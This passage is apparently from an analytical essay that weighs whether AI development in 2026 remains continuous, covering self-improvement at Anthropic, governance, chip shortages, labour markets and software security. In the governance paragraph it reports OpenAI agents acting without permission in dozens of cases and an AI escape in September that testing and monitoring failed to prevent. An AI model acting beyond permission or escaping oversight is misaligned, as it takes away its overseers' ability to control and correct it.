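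AI remains on the continuous path, as Makrehchi defines it, when judged by self-improvement. Anthropic reported in September that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, by which it means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. But supervision is a poor test of whether AI has left that path, because the self-improvement loop could become self-sustaining while people still approved every step.

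Governance looks closest to a rupture. Incident reporting works to some extent, since OpenAI has disclosed dozens of cases in which its agents acted without permission. Law also has some effect, since OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that explains how its safety practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. But testing and monitoring did not prevent the escape in September, and the controls introduced since then have only a two-month track record.

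The resource test gives the clearest evidence of continuity, because OpenAI is still short of chips. In September, demand for Astra strained the company's computing capacity so much that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

The labour market also seems to be absorbing AI gradually so far. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Thompson's finding that, as of May 2026, American economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Software security is under more strain, because AI finds serious flaws faster than people can repair them.

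Makrehchi adds that history contains no true singularities, since even the printing press and nuclear weapons eventually came under some form of governance. That is a reason to expect institutions to adapt again, although neither invention could help design its successor.
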